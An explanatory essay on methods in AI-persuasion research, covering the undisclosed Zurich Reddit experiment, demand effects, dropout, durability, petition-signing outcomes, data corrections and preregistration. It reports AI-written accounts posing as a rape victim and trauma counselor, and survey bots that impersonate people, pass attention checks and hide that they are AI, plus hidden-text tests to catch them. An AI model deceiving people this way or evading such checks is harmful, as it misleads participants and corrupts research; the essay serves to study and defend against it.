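Researchers could learn more about persuasion in ordinary life if participants didn't know about the study. A group at the University of Zurich tried this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025) where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For several months, they posted AI-written replies from multiple accounts without disclosing the use of AI, and they told the moderators only afterward.

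The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, announcing that its accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

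One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first. This group had not asked, and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it wrote to the moderators that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations the commission made when it reviewed the study, and that the commission would review studies more strictly.

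The researchers eventually decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal steps against the university and the researchers.

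The deception was much more serious than a canvassing researcher's failure to mention that a survey and a visit are connected. People on the forum had not agreed to any study, and some confided in or argued with a commenter whose claimed trauma was invented. The experiment also couldn't show how often AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life, because everyone who posts on that forum has asked for counterarguments.

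Velez and colleagues took a more defensible approach by getting consent and warning people that they might encounter persuasive information, though this made the study somewhat less realistic. Canvassing researchers can also work with political groups that would contact voters anyway. The same approach would suit a campaign that already uses AI to text voters and tells them so. A researcher could randomly leave some people off the campaign's list, then compare them with everyone on it, including people who never replied. Official records would show who voted, so measuring turnout wouldn't require a survey. Campaigns may be the main obstacle, since the companies selling these services told NPR that their clients would rather not say they use them.

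## How attitudes are measured after a chatbot conversation

AI persuasion researchers, like canvassing researchers, have to ask people what they think, so demand effects and differential attrition can bias the results in both fields. People may also sincerely change their minds but revert within weeks, or never act on their new opinion.

### Answers meant to please

Canvassing researchers made their surveys look unrelated to the visit. In most chatbot studies the connection is obvious, because a participant rates a policy, spends several minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then sees the same question again. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tried to limit demand effects by not drawing attention to how its chatbots framed their arguments about defense spending, but after the chat it asked participants "to reassess your opinion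 on public expenditures," which comes close to asking for a change.

Participants who guess the study's purpose may move toward the chatbot's position to be helpful, or they may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which hides a real change. Hackenburg and colleagues had their British participants explain their initial views in writing before the chat, which may have made some of them more reluctant to change those views. A control group doesn't solve the problem, because the control participants chatted about cats and had no argument to go along with.

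Researchers can measure demand effects by telling a randomly chosen group of participants what they expect to find. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, which repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants. Knowing the researchers' expectations did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently change them. This is reassuring about online surveys in general, but the experiments did not involve chatbots, and several minutes with a polite conversation partner might make participants more eager to oblige.

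Two chatbot studies offer indirect evidence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people on 60 of the British policy positions. Every chatbot used the most persuasive prompt from the earlier British research, and only the disclosure shown to participants varied. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned randomly chosen participants before the chat, and in one experiment they also told some of them the model's specific motives. The warning also gave participants some protection against persuasion.

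If participants mainly wanted to please the researchers, telling them the chatbot's purpose should have made them shift their answers more. They shifted less, which counts against a large demand effect. But a warning also puts people on guard, so it may have reduced genuine persuasion by more than it increased the wish to please. The chatbot's purpose may also differ from what participants think the researchers hope to find.

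Velez and colleagues found a tenfold gap between open and stealth persuasion, but the two kinds of conversation also differed in length and timing, so the gap doesn't measure demand effects. In a direct test, researchers would survey everyone on the same later day. A random half would get a survey openly linked to the chat, and the other half would get one that looked unrelated. Any difference in the chatbot's measured effect between the two halves would then come from knowing about the link.

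### When the wrong people quit

Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016) found that canvassing can change who answers a follow-up survey. They studied visits, phone calls and mail to 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election. Canvassers asked people which issue mattered most to them, and made an economic case for Barack Obama to those who were undecided or leaning toward a candidate. A survey firm later phoned voters for what it called a one-minute opinion survey and did not mention the visit.

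Among people who seldom voted, those assigned to a visit were less likely to answer the survey. The visits may have reduced support for Obama and almost certainly didn't increase it. But nobody had asked these voters for their opinions before the canvass, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether the people who answered in each group had held similar opinions beforehand.

One study used several statistical methods to deal with missing survey answers. To test one of them, the researchers deleted 500 known answers and predicted them from the voters' other characteristics. The predictions were right about 75 percent of the time, which is better than guessing. But all 500 voters had answered the survey, so the test can't show how well the method works for voters who didn't.

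Dropout can make a chatbot look persuasive even when it changes nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy and 1,000 talk with a neutral one. Half of each group supports the policy, and nobody changes their mind, but some opponents get annoyed with the first chatbot and leave the study. Supporters then make up more than half of the people remaining in that group, but still only half of the neutral group.

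| | Neutral chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who finish | 490 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Opponents who finish | 490 of 500 | 430 of 500 |
| Support among those who finish | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Nobody changed their view, yet the chatbot appears to have raised support by 3.3 percentage points. Researchers would catch this error in most chatbot studies because they also ask for people's views before the conversation and can compare each person's two answers.

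The first answer doesn't help if people quit because the chatbot is pushing them the other way. Suppose it moves 500 people 10 points toward its position and 500 people 10 points away, so the true average effect is zero. If 60 of the people it alienated quit, the average change among the rest is:

(500 × 10 − 440 × 10) ÷ 940 = 0.6 points

This error is small, but nothing in the data would reveal it.

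Lin and colleagues compared chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so both groups faced a similar task. Among people who completed the opening questions, 6 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Canada did not finish the study. In Poland, 11 percent of those who started the study did not finish. The researchers found no evidence that the choice of chatbot affected the dropout rate in any country.

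Even with equal dropout rates, the groups could differ if Trump supporters were quitting the Harris chatbot and Harris supporters were quitting the Trump chatbot. The people left in each group would then have been more favorable to their chatbot's candidate from the start. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the initial views of the Americans who finished. The groups differed by about 2 points on the 100-point preference scale, well within what chance would produce.

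In the British experiments on 707 positions, only 2 to 4 percent of participants quit after being assigned to a condition, but the rate varied between chatbots. In the first experiment, 10.6 percent of those who talked with the smallest model quit, compared with 3.1 percent of the control group. In the second, 4.9 percent of those who talked with GPT-4.5 quit, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group.

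When Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that everyone who quit had kept their original opinion, GPT-4.5's effect in the second experiment fell only from 11.4 points to 11.0. If the chatbot had instead moved every one of these people 50 points in the wrong direction, the effect would fall by another 2.5 points (0.049 × 50), to about 8.5.

Dropout could much more easily erase the smallest model's effect, which was only 1.1 points after the researchers' adjustment. That effect would disappear if the people who quit had moved 11 points in the opposite direction. The large effects measured minutes after a chat can withstand this much dropout, but effects as small as those of canvassing might not.

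### How much remains after a month

In their first experiment, the British researchers surveyed people again one month after the conversations with GPT-4o. They compared the treatment and control groups in each survey, using only people who had answered both.

| Treatment | Effect right away | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
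| Second conversation, on a new issue | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Reading a 200-word message | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

*Points on a 100-point scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals.*

The conversation's advantage over the short message fell from nearly 3 points at first to close to zero a month later. The later estimates are too imprecise to show that the two were equally effective, but the decline was statistically significant (p = 0.019). Researchers who measured attitudes only on the first day would have concluded that conversation is clearly better than a short message.

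The remaining effect also looks closer in size to the effect of canvassing. If answers on this scale have a standard deviation of about 28 points, 3.2 to 3.8 points is 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. The more successful doorstep experiments on deep canvassing found effects of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, although those were averages over several follow-up surveys.

Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month later (41 days, according to the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*), and 84 percent responded. The researchers estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. If the effect had vanished among people who didn't respond, that share would be a quarter.

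The researchers' main method related how far each person's answer had moved right after the chat to how far it had moved by the follow-up, rather than comparing the randomly assigned groups. The slope, adjusted for the first answer, was 0.34, which they interpreted as the share of the immediate change that lasted.

Random error can produce a similar slope without any persuasion. Suppose a woman whose usual answer is 60 accidentally answers 70 in the first survey. Her next two answers will probably both be lower, so she will appear to have made a lasting change. Adjusting for the first answer doesn't fully remove the problem. If nobody's opinion moves, all three answers contain the same amount of random error, and any two surveys have a correlation of r, the adjusted slope will be:

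r ÷ (1 + r)

At a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 0.47, which is higher than the 0.34 Lin and colleagues found. They argue that outside influences are unlikely to explain their result, because people gave the first two answers only about eight minutes apart. The short gap makes news events an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out error in the answers, and the slope is informative only to the extent that the immediate changes were real.

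Comparing the two randomly assigned groups again at the follow-up avoids this problem. On candidate preference, 26 percent of the original effect remained, but this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In people's stated votes, the difference in support for Harris was 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), about the same as on the first day, while the difference for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to zero (−2.6 to 2.6).

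Lin and colleagues preferred the slope because, in their simulations, it detected a lasting effect 85 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the direct comparison. That sensitivity is less valuable because the slope can also show persuasion when there is only noise. The British experiments provide better evidence that part of the effect lasts a month, because they compared randomly assigned groups and had far more participants.

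Results over other intervals vary. In the later British experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15 percent of the AI models' effect remained after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a shift in moral judgments that was slightly larger after two weeks than on the first day. But that study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

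Neither Lin and colleagues nor the researchers who tested 707 positions describe showing people an opposing argument before the follow-up. Canvassing researchers did this in Miami with an attack ad, and in the jail policy experiment with a counter-message that limited the effect. The American chatbot participants were, however, living through a presidential campaign, and at the end of the first session the researchers told them that the AI had instructions to persuade them and that they shouldn't treat its messages as impartial advice. Any lasting effect therefore lasted despite a warning and presumably some opposing messages, but only an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear a counterargument can show how much difference it makes.

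### Whether people act on what they say

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that the study had not measured real behavior, such as turnout or donations. The study did ask people how likely they were to vote. Supporters of each American candidate answered about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking with their own candidate's chatbot than after talking with the opponent's. But these answers measure only intent, and many of these people had already said they were certain to vote.

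In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did right after the chat. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

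Participants who said they were willing to sign then had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaign and submit the form. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They also gave participants chances to donate to the organization behind the petition.

| Behavior | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 | +19.7 |
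| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 | +6.1 |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 | Not measured |

*Effect of a persuasive conversation compared with a neutral one, in percentage points.*

The first experiment also let people raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times. The persuasive conversations added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was not statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

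The researchers checked whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which tested eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that people whose opinions changed were no more likely to sign. They are also very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

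The results for individual strategies are more informative. In the first experiment, prompting the chatbot to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the information strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest additional signatures. Letting the chatbot choose among all the strategies, which included asking people to make a specific plan and to agree to a series of small commitments, produced the most.

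Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters may have had little room to move up a seven-point scale, but they may never have thought of signing. The canvassing conversations about abortion in New England also increased interest in taking action more clearly than they changed views.

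A test that measures only attitudes can miss a chatbot's ability to mobilize people who already agree with it. It may also misjudge which models and prompts most affect behavior. A company might conclude that a new model was no more persuasive than the last because it changed no more minds, even if it got many more people to sign, donate or vote. The finding that chatbots persuade by supplying large amounts of information may also apply to opinions but not to actions.

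Measuring behavior has some of the same problems as measuring attitudes. Participants were offered the petition right after the chat, within the same paid study, so some may have signed to be helpful. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than voting or volunteering. But a signature still counts if the person later loses interest, so fading effects matter less for a petition than for an election weeks away. They matter more for a charity that wants regular donations, since the increase in giving to Save the Children was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

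## Checking that the data and the participants are real

Researchers can deal with dropout, demand effects and fading and still get a wrong answer if their data contain errors or some of their participants are not people. Canvassing researchers learned to worry about invented data in 2015. In 2026, a prize-winning chatbot study turned out to have errors in its public data, which is a much less serious problem. Unlike the Miami researchers, chatbot researchers also have to worry about AI programs that fill in surveys for money.

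### The conspiracy study and its correction

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo made Americans less confident in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and explained why. The AI model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A computer then randomly assigned each person to a three-round conversation in which the chatbot either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again.

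In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. The 20 percent reduction in the abstract is relative to people's initial belief, so someone who started at 80 would typically end near 64. In the first experiment, the effect did not fade significantly after ten days or two months.

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a possible problem while a journal evaluates it. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset made it hard to reproduce some published values. When Costello and colleagues investigated, they found that their paper and their code applied different screening rules. They also found that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the dataset.

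In this study's first experiment, screening excluded 28 percent of the people who completed the opening questions. Some believed no conspiracy theory, or described something that the AI model didn't classify as one. Others rated their own theory below 50, or the model summarized it inaccurately. These rules use information from before the conversation, so applying them differently changes whom the result describes but shouldn't favor either group. Extra rows in the data could be a bigger problem, for instance if they count someone twice.

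On September 29, 2026, the researchers posted corrected files in their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The original abstract reported 2,190 participants. The corrected screening leaves 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The average reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. A companion package contains the code, a list of corrections and survey files without identifying details, so outsiders can rerun the analysis from an early stage.

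Costello and colleagues say that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had independently obtained the same results in two experiments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which some of the original researchers again reduced conspiracy beliefs. The errors therefore give little reason to doubt that the original conversations reduced those beliefs.

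### What checks before publication would have caught

LaCour's public file reproduced his published effect exactly, but he could not provide the original survey data. Costello and colleagues' file failed to reproduce some of their numbers, but they reported the problem to *Science* themselves and gave the journal their raw data. The notice does not allege fabrication.

An editor who had rerun both analyses before publication would therefore have passed LaCour's paper and questioned Costello and colleagues' paper. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that journals should fully rerun results from authors' data and code before accepting a paper. Someone would also have to compare the code with the screening rules in the text to catch a mismatch between them.

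This would catch honest mistakes but not competent fraud, which takes outside evidence to detect, such as confirmation from the survey firm. Simply asking for the data before publication would stop some papers. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that a psychology journal retracted a survey study about five months after publication because its only author refused to share the data with the editors.

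These checks take skilled work, and AI may eventually reduce that work. But in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that researchers with AI help were no better than those without it at assessing whether results could be reproduced.

### AI programs that take surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It uses an AI model to answer as someone with a particular age, income, education and party, and keeps its answers consistent across questions. It can also imitate human reading speed, mouse movements and typing, including typos.

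Researchers often use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch careless participants. Westwood's program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of these checks. It also declined 97.7 percent of requests to do things that would reveal it was an AI, such as writing computer code or quoting the Constitution. Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete, so running the program would be very profitable if surveys paid $1.50.

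A sample that includes such programs could produce false evidence of persuasion. Westwood gave his program an experiment that measures whether support for attacking a country is higher when the country is not a democracy. Support was 34 points higher in the program's answers, compared with 9 points among the human participants in Mummolo and Peterson's earlier study. When Westwood asked the program what the study was about, its answer was usually correct. Random assignment does not prevent such false evidence, because the treatment changes the programs' answers.

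### How often it happens

Westwood showed that a program could pass as a person, but he did not measure how many already do. In most of his trials, he generated the answers directly, without using the part of the program that imitates human typing. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a fake account on a platform that checks members' devices and tracks their behavior over time. This is a fair objection, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

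Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that researchers in a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as completed by AI. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, they flagged about 16 percent of 400. Their detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But Westwood pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the detector.

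*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers published their tests and tried them on people they had met in person. They started with 12 tests and kept the five that best separated people from AI programs. One checks for unnatural typing, and two others hide instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person can't see.

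| Source of responses | Responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The tests caught every commercial AI program that had simple instructions for taking the survey and avoiding detection, and all six programs that independent experts had built without knowing the tests. They never caught the program built by a seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practice on them. But that program took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. This expense protects researchers from fraud for profit only until the programs get cheaper, and it won't stop someone willing to lose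 money to change a result.

Some of the failures are false alarms. If the tests catch every AI program and wrongly flag 2.4 percent of people, the share of AI programs is:

(failure rate − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024)

That gives about 4 percent for Prolific and 40 percent for MTurk. The Prolific figure could be zero, since its failure rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of the people surveyed in person. Some online participants may also have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers.

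The effect that researchers measure is a weighted average. If q is the share of AI programs, and a chatbot moves people by h points and programs by a points, the measured effect is:

(1 − q) × h + q × a

If a chatbot didn't persuade people at all but moved the programs posing as participants by 30 points, it would appear to have an effect of 1.2 points when programs made up 4 percent of the sample, and 12 points when they made up 40 percent. An error of 1.2 points hardly matters for the 9-point effects researchers find right after a conversation. It matters much more for the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months. If the programs ignore the chatbot instead, they make a real effect look smaller.

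### People who get help from AI

Real people can also have AI write some of their survey answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This is a warning sign of AI use but doesn't prove it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on MTurk. They recommend recording keystrokes.

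Participants who use AI to write their answers are a particular problem for chatbot studies, which ask people to explain their views and write replies. Someone who pastes the chatbot's argument into another AI model and returns its answer may barely read either. Costello and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their second experiment. The effect was smaller than in the first, but they also changed how they asked about conspiracy theories, so the difference doesn't show that AI use had inflated the first result.

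Many researchers still look for AI-written answers by eye. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen AI-written ones. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style, and only five of the 44 had used automated detectors.

### What a voter list adds

Surveys that anyone can join are the easiest to flood with fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through professional and social media networks. The survey received 32 responses in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the new ones.

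When a canvassing experiment starts from a voter list, a swindler can't create a thousand extra participants, because only people on the list receive an invitation. Later, a canvasser sees someone come to the door. Researchers can also compare the survey answers with the person's age and past voting in official records.

The voter list limits the number of false participants, but neither the list nor the canvasser's visit guarantees that real participants answer the follow-up survey themselves. A voter could meet the canvasser on Saturday and have an AI program answer the online questions on Tuesday. Verasight, a survey company, says in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that it checks its members against phone records and the voter file, yet 8.6 percent of its responses failed Zhang and colleagues' tests.

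Chatbot researchers can also recruit from voter lists, as Velez and colleagues did for their eight-week experiment. Westwood recommends this when a study needs especially reliable data. But very few invited voters may enroll, which helps explain why most researchers use paid panels instead.

### Records that could authenticate a chatbot study

A chatbot study creates more records than a doorstep conversation, and other companies hold copies of some of them. An auditor could check whether these records match.

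| Record | What it can confirm | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and payments | Separate accounts joined and received money | Panel company |
| Time stamps | When each person answered and chatted | Survey company |
| Server logs | Requests reached a particular model | AI company |
| Transcripts and prompts | What the chatbot and participant wrote | AI company, if it keeps them |
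| Raw files and code | How the answers became the final results | Usually nobody |

For example, if 2,094 people each have three rounds of conversation with the model, it must produce about 6,300 replies. The AI company's usage records should show at least that many requests on the days when the survey company's time stamps show people chatting. The panel company should have paid about 2,094 people.

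The exact model version also matters, because two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. Another researcher couldn't tell from "GPT-4o" alone which one to test. Under GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 reporting checklist for behavioral research with AI models, researchers should report the exact version and the date of access, but they don't always follow it closely. The checklist for *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) lists only "gpt-4o" for this item. The checklist for *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes model names and access dates, with a caution that the company may change which model a name refers to.

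Finally, researchers should keep the original export unchanged and use code for every exclusion and calculation, so that others can trace each participant from the raw file to the final table. They can also publish a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum published on the day data collection ends would show that nobody had edited the file since, but not that the answers were genuine.

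### What researchers publish and what privacy prevents

Costello and colleagues now publish much of this chain. Their archive shows how many people each screening rule removed, defines every variable and includes checksums. The checksums were made for the 2026 correction, so they can't show whether anyone changed the data in 2024. The researchers also published their prompts and created a website where readers could browse the conversations.

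But the corrected files in the archive leave out some of the best evidence that the participants were real. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers removed exact times, IP addresses, device details and everything people wrote in their own words. They also replaced the participant numbers and kept the key linking the new numbers to the old ones to themselves, so an outsider can't ask the panel company whether a particular row belongs to someone it paid.

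The researchers had good reason to do this, because people may reveal details about their health, family or employer in a political conversation, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. After the study, Costello and colleagues opened a public version of their chatbot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 34 percent of the participants who used it had clicked a button refusing the use of their data. People who distrust researchers most may be especially likely to refuse, so even a complete public record would leave out some of the people who matter most in a study of conspiracy beliefs.

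Publishing edited transcripts is a partial solution. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends releasing full conversations with personal details removed and every change marked. For records that researchers can't safely publish, a journal or another trusted party could inspect the originals privately. Costello and colleagues gave *Science* their raw data, so such checks are possible. Journals could do them routinely instead of waiting for a problem.

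### Why fabrication is easier now

Costello and colleagues' transcripts are good evidence for their study partly because writing thousands of believable conversations by hand would once have been an enormous job. A forger could now have one AI model play the participants and another play the persuasive chatbot. At Westwood's cost of $0.05 per survey, 2,000 invented participants would cost about $100. Broockman estimated that paying the real people in LaCour's supposed survey would cost $1 million.

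The invented answers could also be more convincing than LaCour's. Westwood's program made more spelling mistakes when posing as someone with less education, and reported higher rent when posing as someone with a higher income. The statistical tests that exposed LaCour's data depended on crude patterns, which a forger can now ask a model to avoid. A forger can also copy from real chatbot data. On Costello and colleagues' public website, for example, 9 percent of people gave a rating of exactly 100 both before and after the conversation, and many wrote replies as short as "ok".

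Even genuine server logs wouldn't expose this kind of fraud. If the forger's AI participants talked with the real chatbot through the real survey website, the time stamps, model version, transcripts and bills from the AI company would all be authentic, even though no people had taken part. An auditor would therefore need to start with the recruitment and payment records, and get them directly from the panel company.

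An auditor could also contact a random sample of participants and ask whether they took part. If a share f of the participants is invented and the auditor picks n of them, the chance of picking only real people is approximately:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If half the participants are invented, a random sample of ten will include at least one invented person 99.9 percent of the time. If a tenth are invented, the sample needs about 44 people for a 99 percent chance of including one. Some real people won't reply or won't remember the study, so the auditor would need a larger sample and couldn't treat every failure to reply as fraud. The auditor can find participants independently if they were recruited from a voter list, but the company would have to forward the question to members of an anonymous panel.

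## Preregistration and replication in published studies and company tests

Genuine data can still mislead if researchers decide what to test or report after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against this if researchers record their plans beforehand, but LaCour made his registry entry six weeks after his article appeared. A chatbot study needs a fuller record than a canvassing study because a researcher can change the chatbot by editing a line of code.

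### What a chatbot study has to fix in advance

The preregistered plan for a chatbot study should include the exact model version, the full instructions and the length of the conversation, along with the usual hypotheses, exclusions and analyses. If the researchers intend to try several models or prompts, the plan should specify how they will choose among them.

The same prompt can lead chatbots to write very different messages when the rest of the setup changes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot built on a newer model used the most persuasive prompt from the British experiments on 707 positions. It made almost three times as many claims per message as the average chatbot in those experiments, and 95.7 percent of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. The most persuasive models and prompts in the British experiments tended to be less accurate, and a result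 from one model doesn't overturn that finding.

Length is also hard to control through instructions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which parts of their earlier conversations about conspiracy theories made them persuasive. When they told the chatbot to be as brief as it could while staying persuasive, its output fell from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. A plan should therefore also set the number of turns and specify whether people who leave early stay in the analysis.

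Costello and colleagues used an AI model to screen out people who hadn't described a conspiracy theory. It excluded more than half of the people who reached that step in the first experiment, and about a fifth in the second, which used a more inclusive prompt. The screening came before the conversation, so it didn't favor either group, but it changed whom the results describe. If a preregistration states only that people without a conspiracy belief will be excluded, researchers can still choose how inclusive the screening is.

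### How choosing the best prompt inflates its effect

Suppose a company writes 20 prompts, each with a true effect of 9 points, and tests each on 100 people. If people's final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their first answers, the standard error for each prompt is 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points. This ignores error in the control group, which all the prompts share.

Some prompts will look better than others by luck. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the apparent winner will have a measured effect of about:

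9 + 1.87 × 2 = 12.7 points

| Prompts tested | Best result with 100 people per prompt | Best result with 1,600 people per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 10.1 |

*Average measured effect of the apparent winner, in points, when every prompt has a true effect of 9.*

The lowest-scoring of the 20 prompts would average 5.3 points. The company might conclude that its best prompt was more than twice as persuasive as its worst, even though the two were equally persuasive.

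The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and measure its effect with another. The second estimate will average 9 points, no matter how many prompts the company tried. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their contest between AI and human persuaders, where they ran new experiments with the prompt that had worked best in the earlier British ones.

Researchers can also report every result and adjust each one toward the group average, with larger adjustments for noisier results. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to look for individual humans who could beat the AI models. The highest of their 318 estimates for human persuaders was still 4 points below the AI average. Without the adjustment, three people appeared significantly better than AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

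Researchers can avoid inflating a prompt's measured effect on opinions by choosing the prompt for some other quality. Velez and colleagues, for example, chose the wording of their hidden instructions so that basic income would come up naturally, and equally often for and against. Their first draft raised it in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing in favor, but in only 2 of 40 when arguing against. They used software to revise the wording, and the final versions raised it in 30 and 23 of 100 new conversations. The versions were less balanced in the first week of real use, when the favorable one raised basic income with 29 percent of participants and the other with 16 percent.

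### What three teams changed

Velez and colleagues posted their plan on August 6, 2026, before they collected any outcomes. They had assigned people to groups two days earlier, and the stealth persuasion had begun the day before. They tested their main predictions as registered and listed six departures from the plan.

Most of the departures from the preregistered plan can't have exaggerated the effect. The researchers used a larger comparison group than planned for the weekly surveys, but they also reported the planned comparison, which gave nearly the same results. For people's ratings of the platform, they used stricter p-values than they had registered. They also changed the platform halfway through to increase exposure, which makes the finding that stealth persuasion had a tiny effect more convincing.

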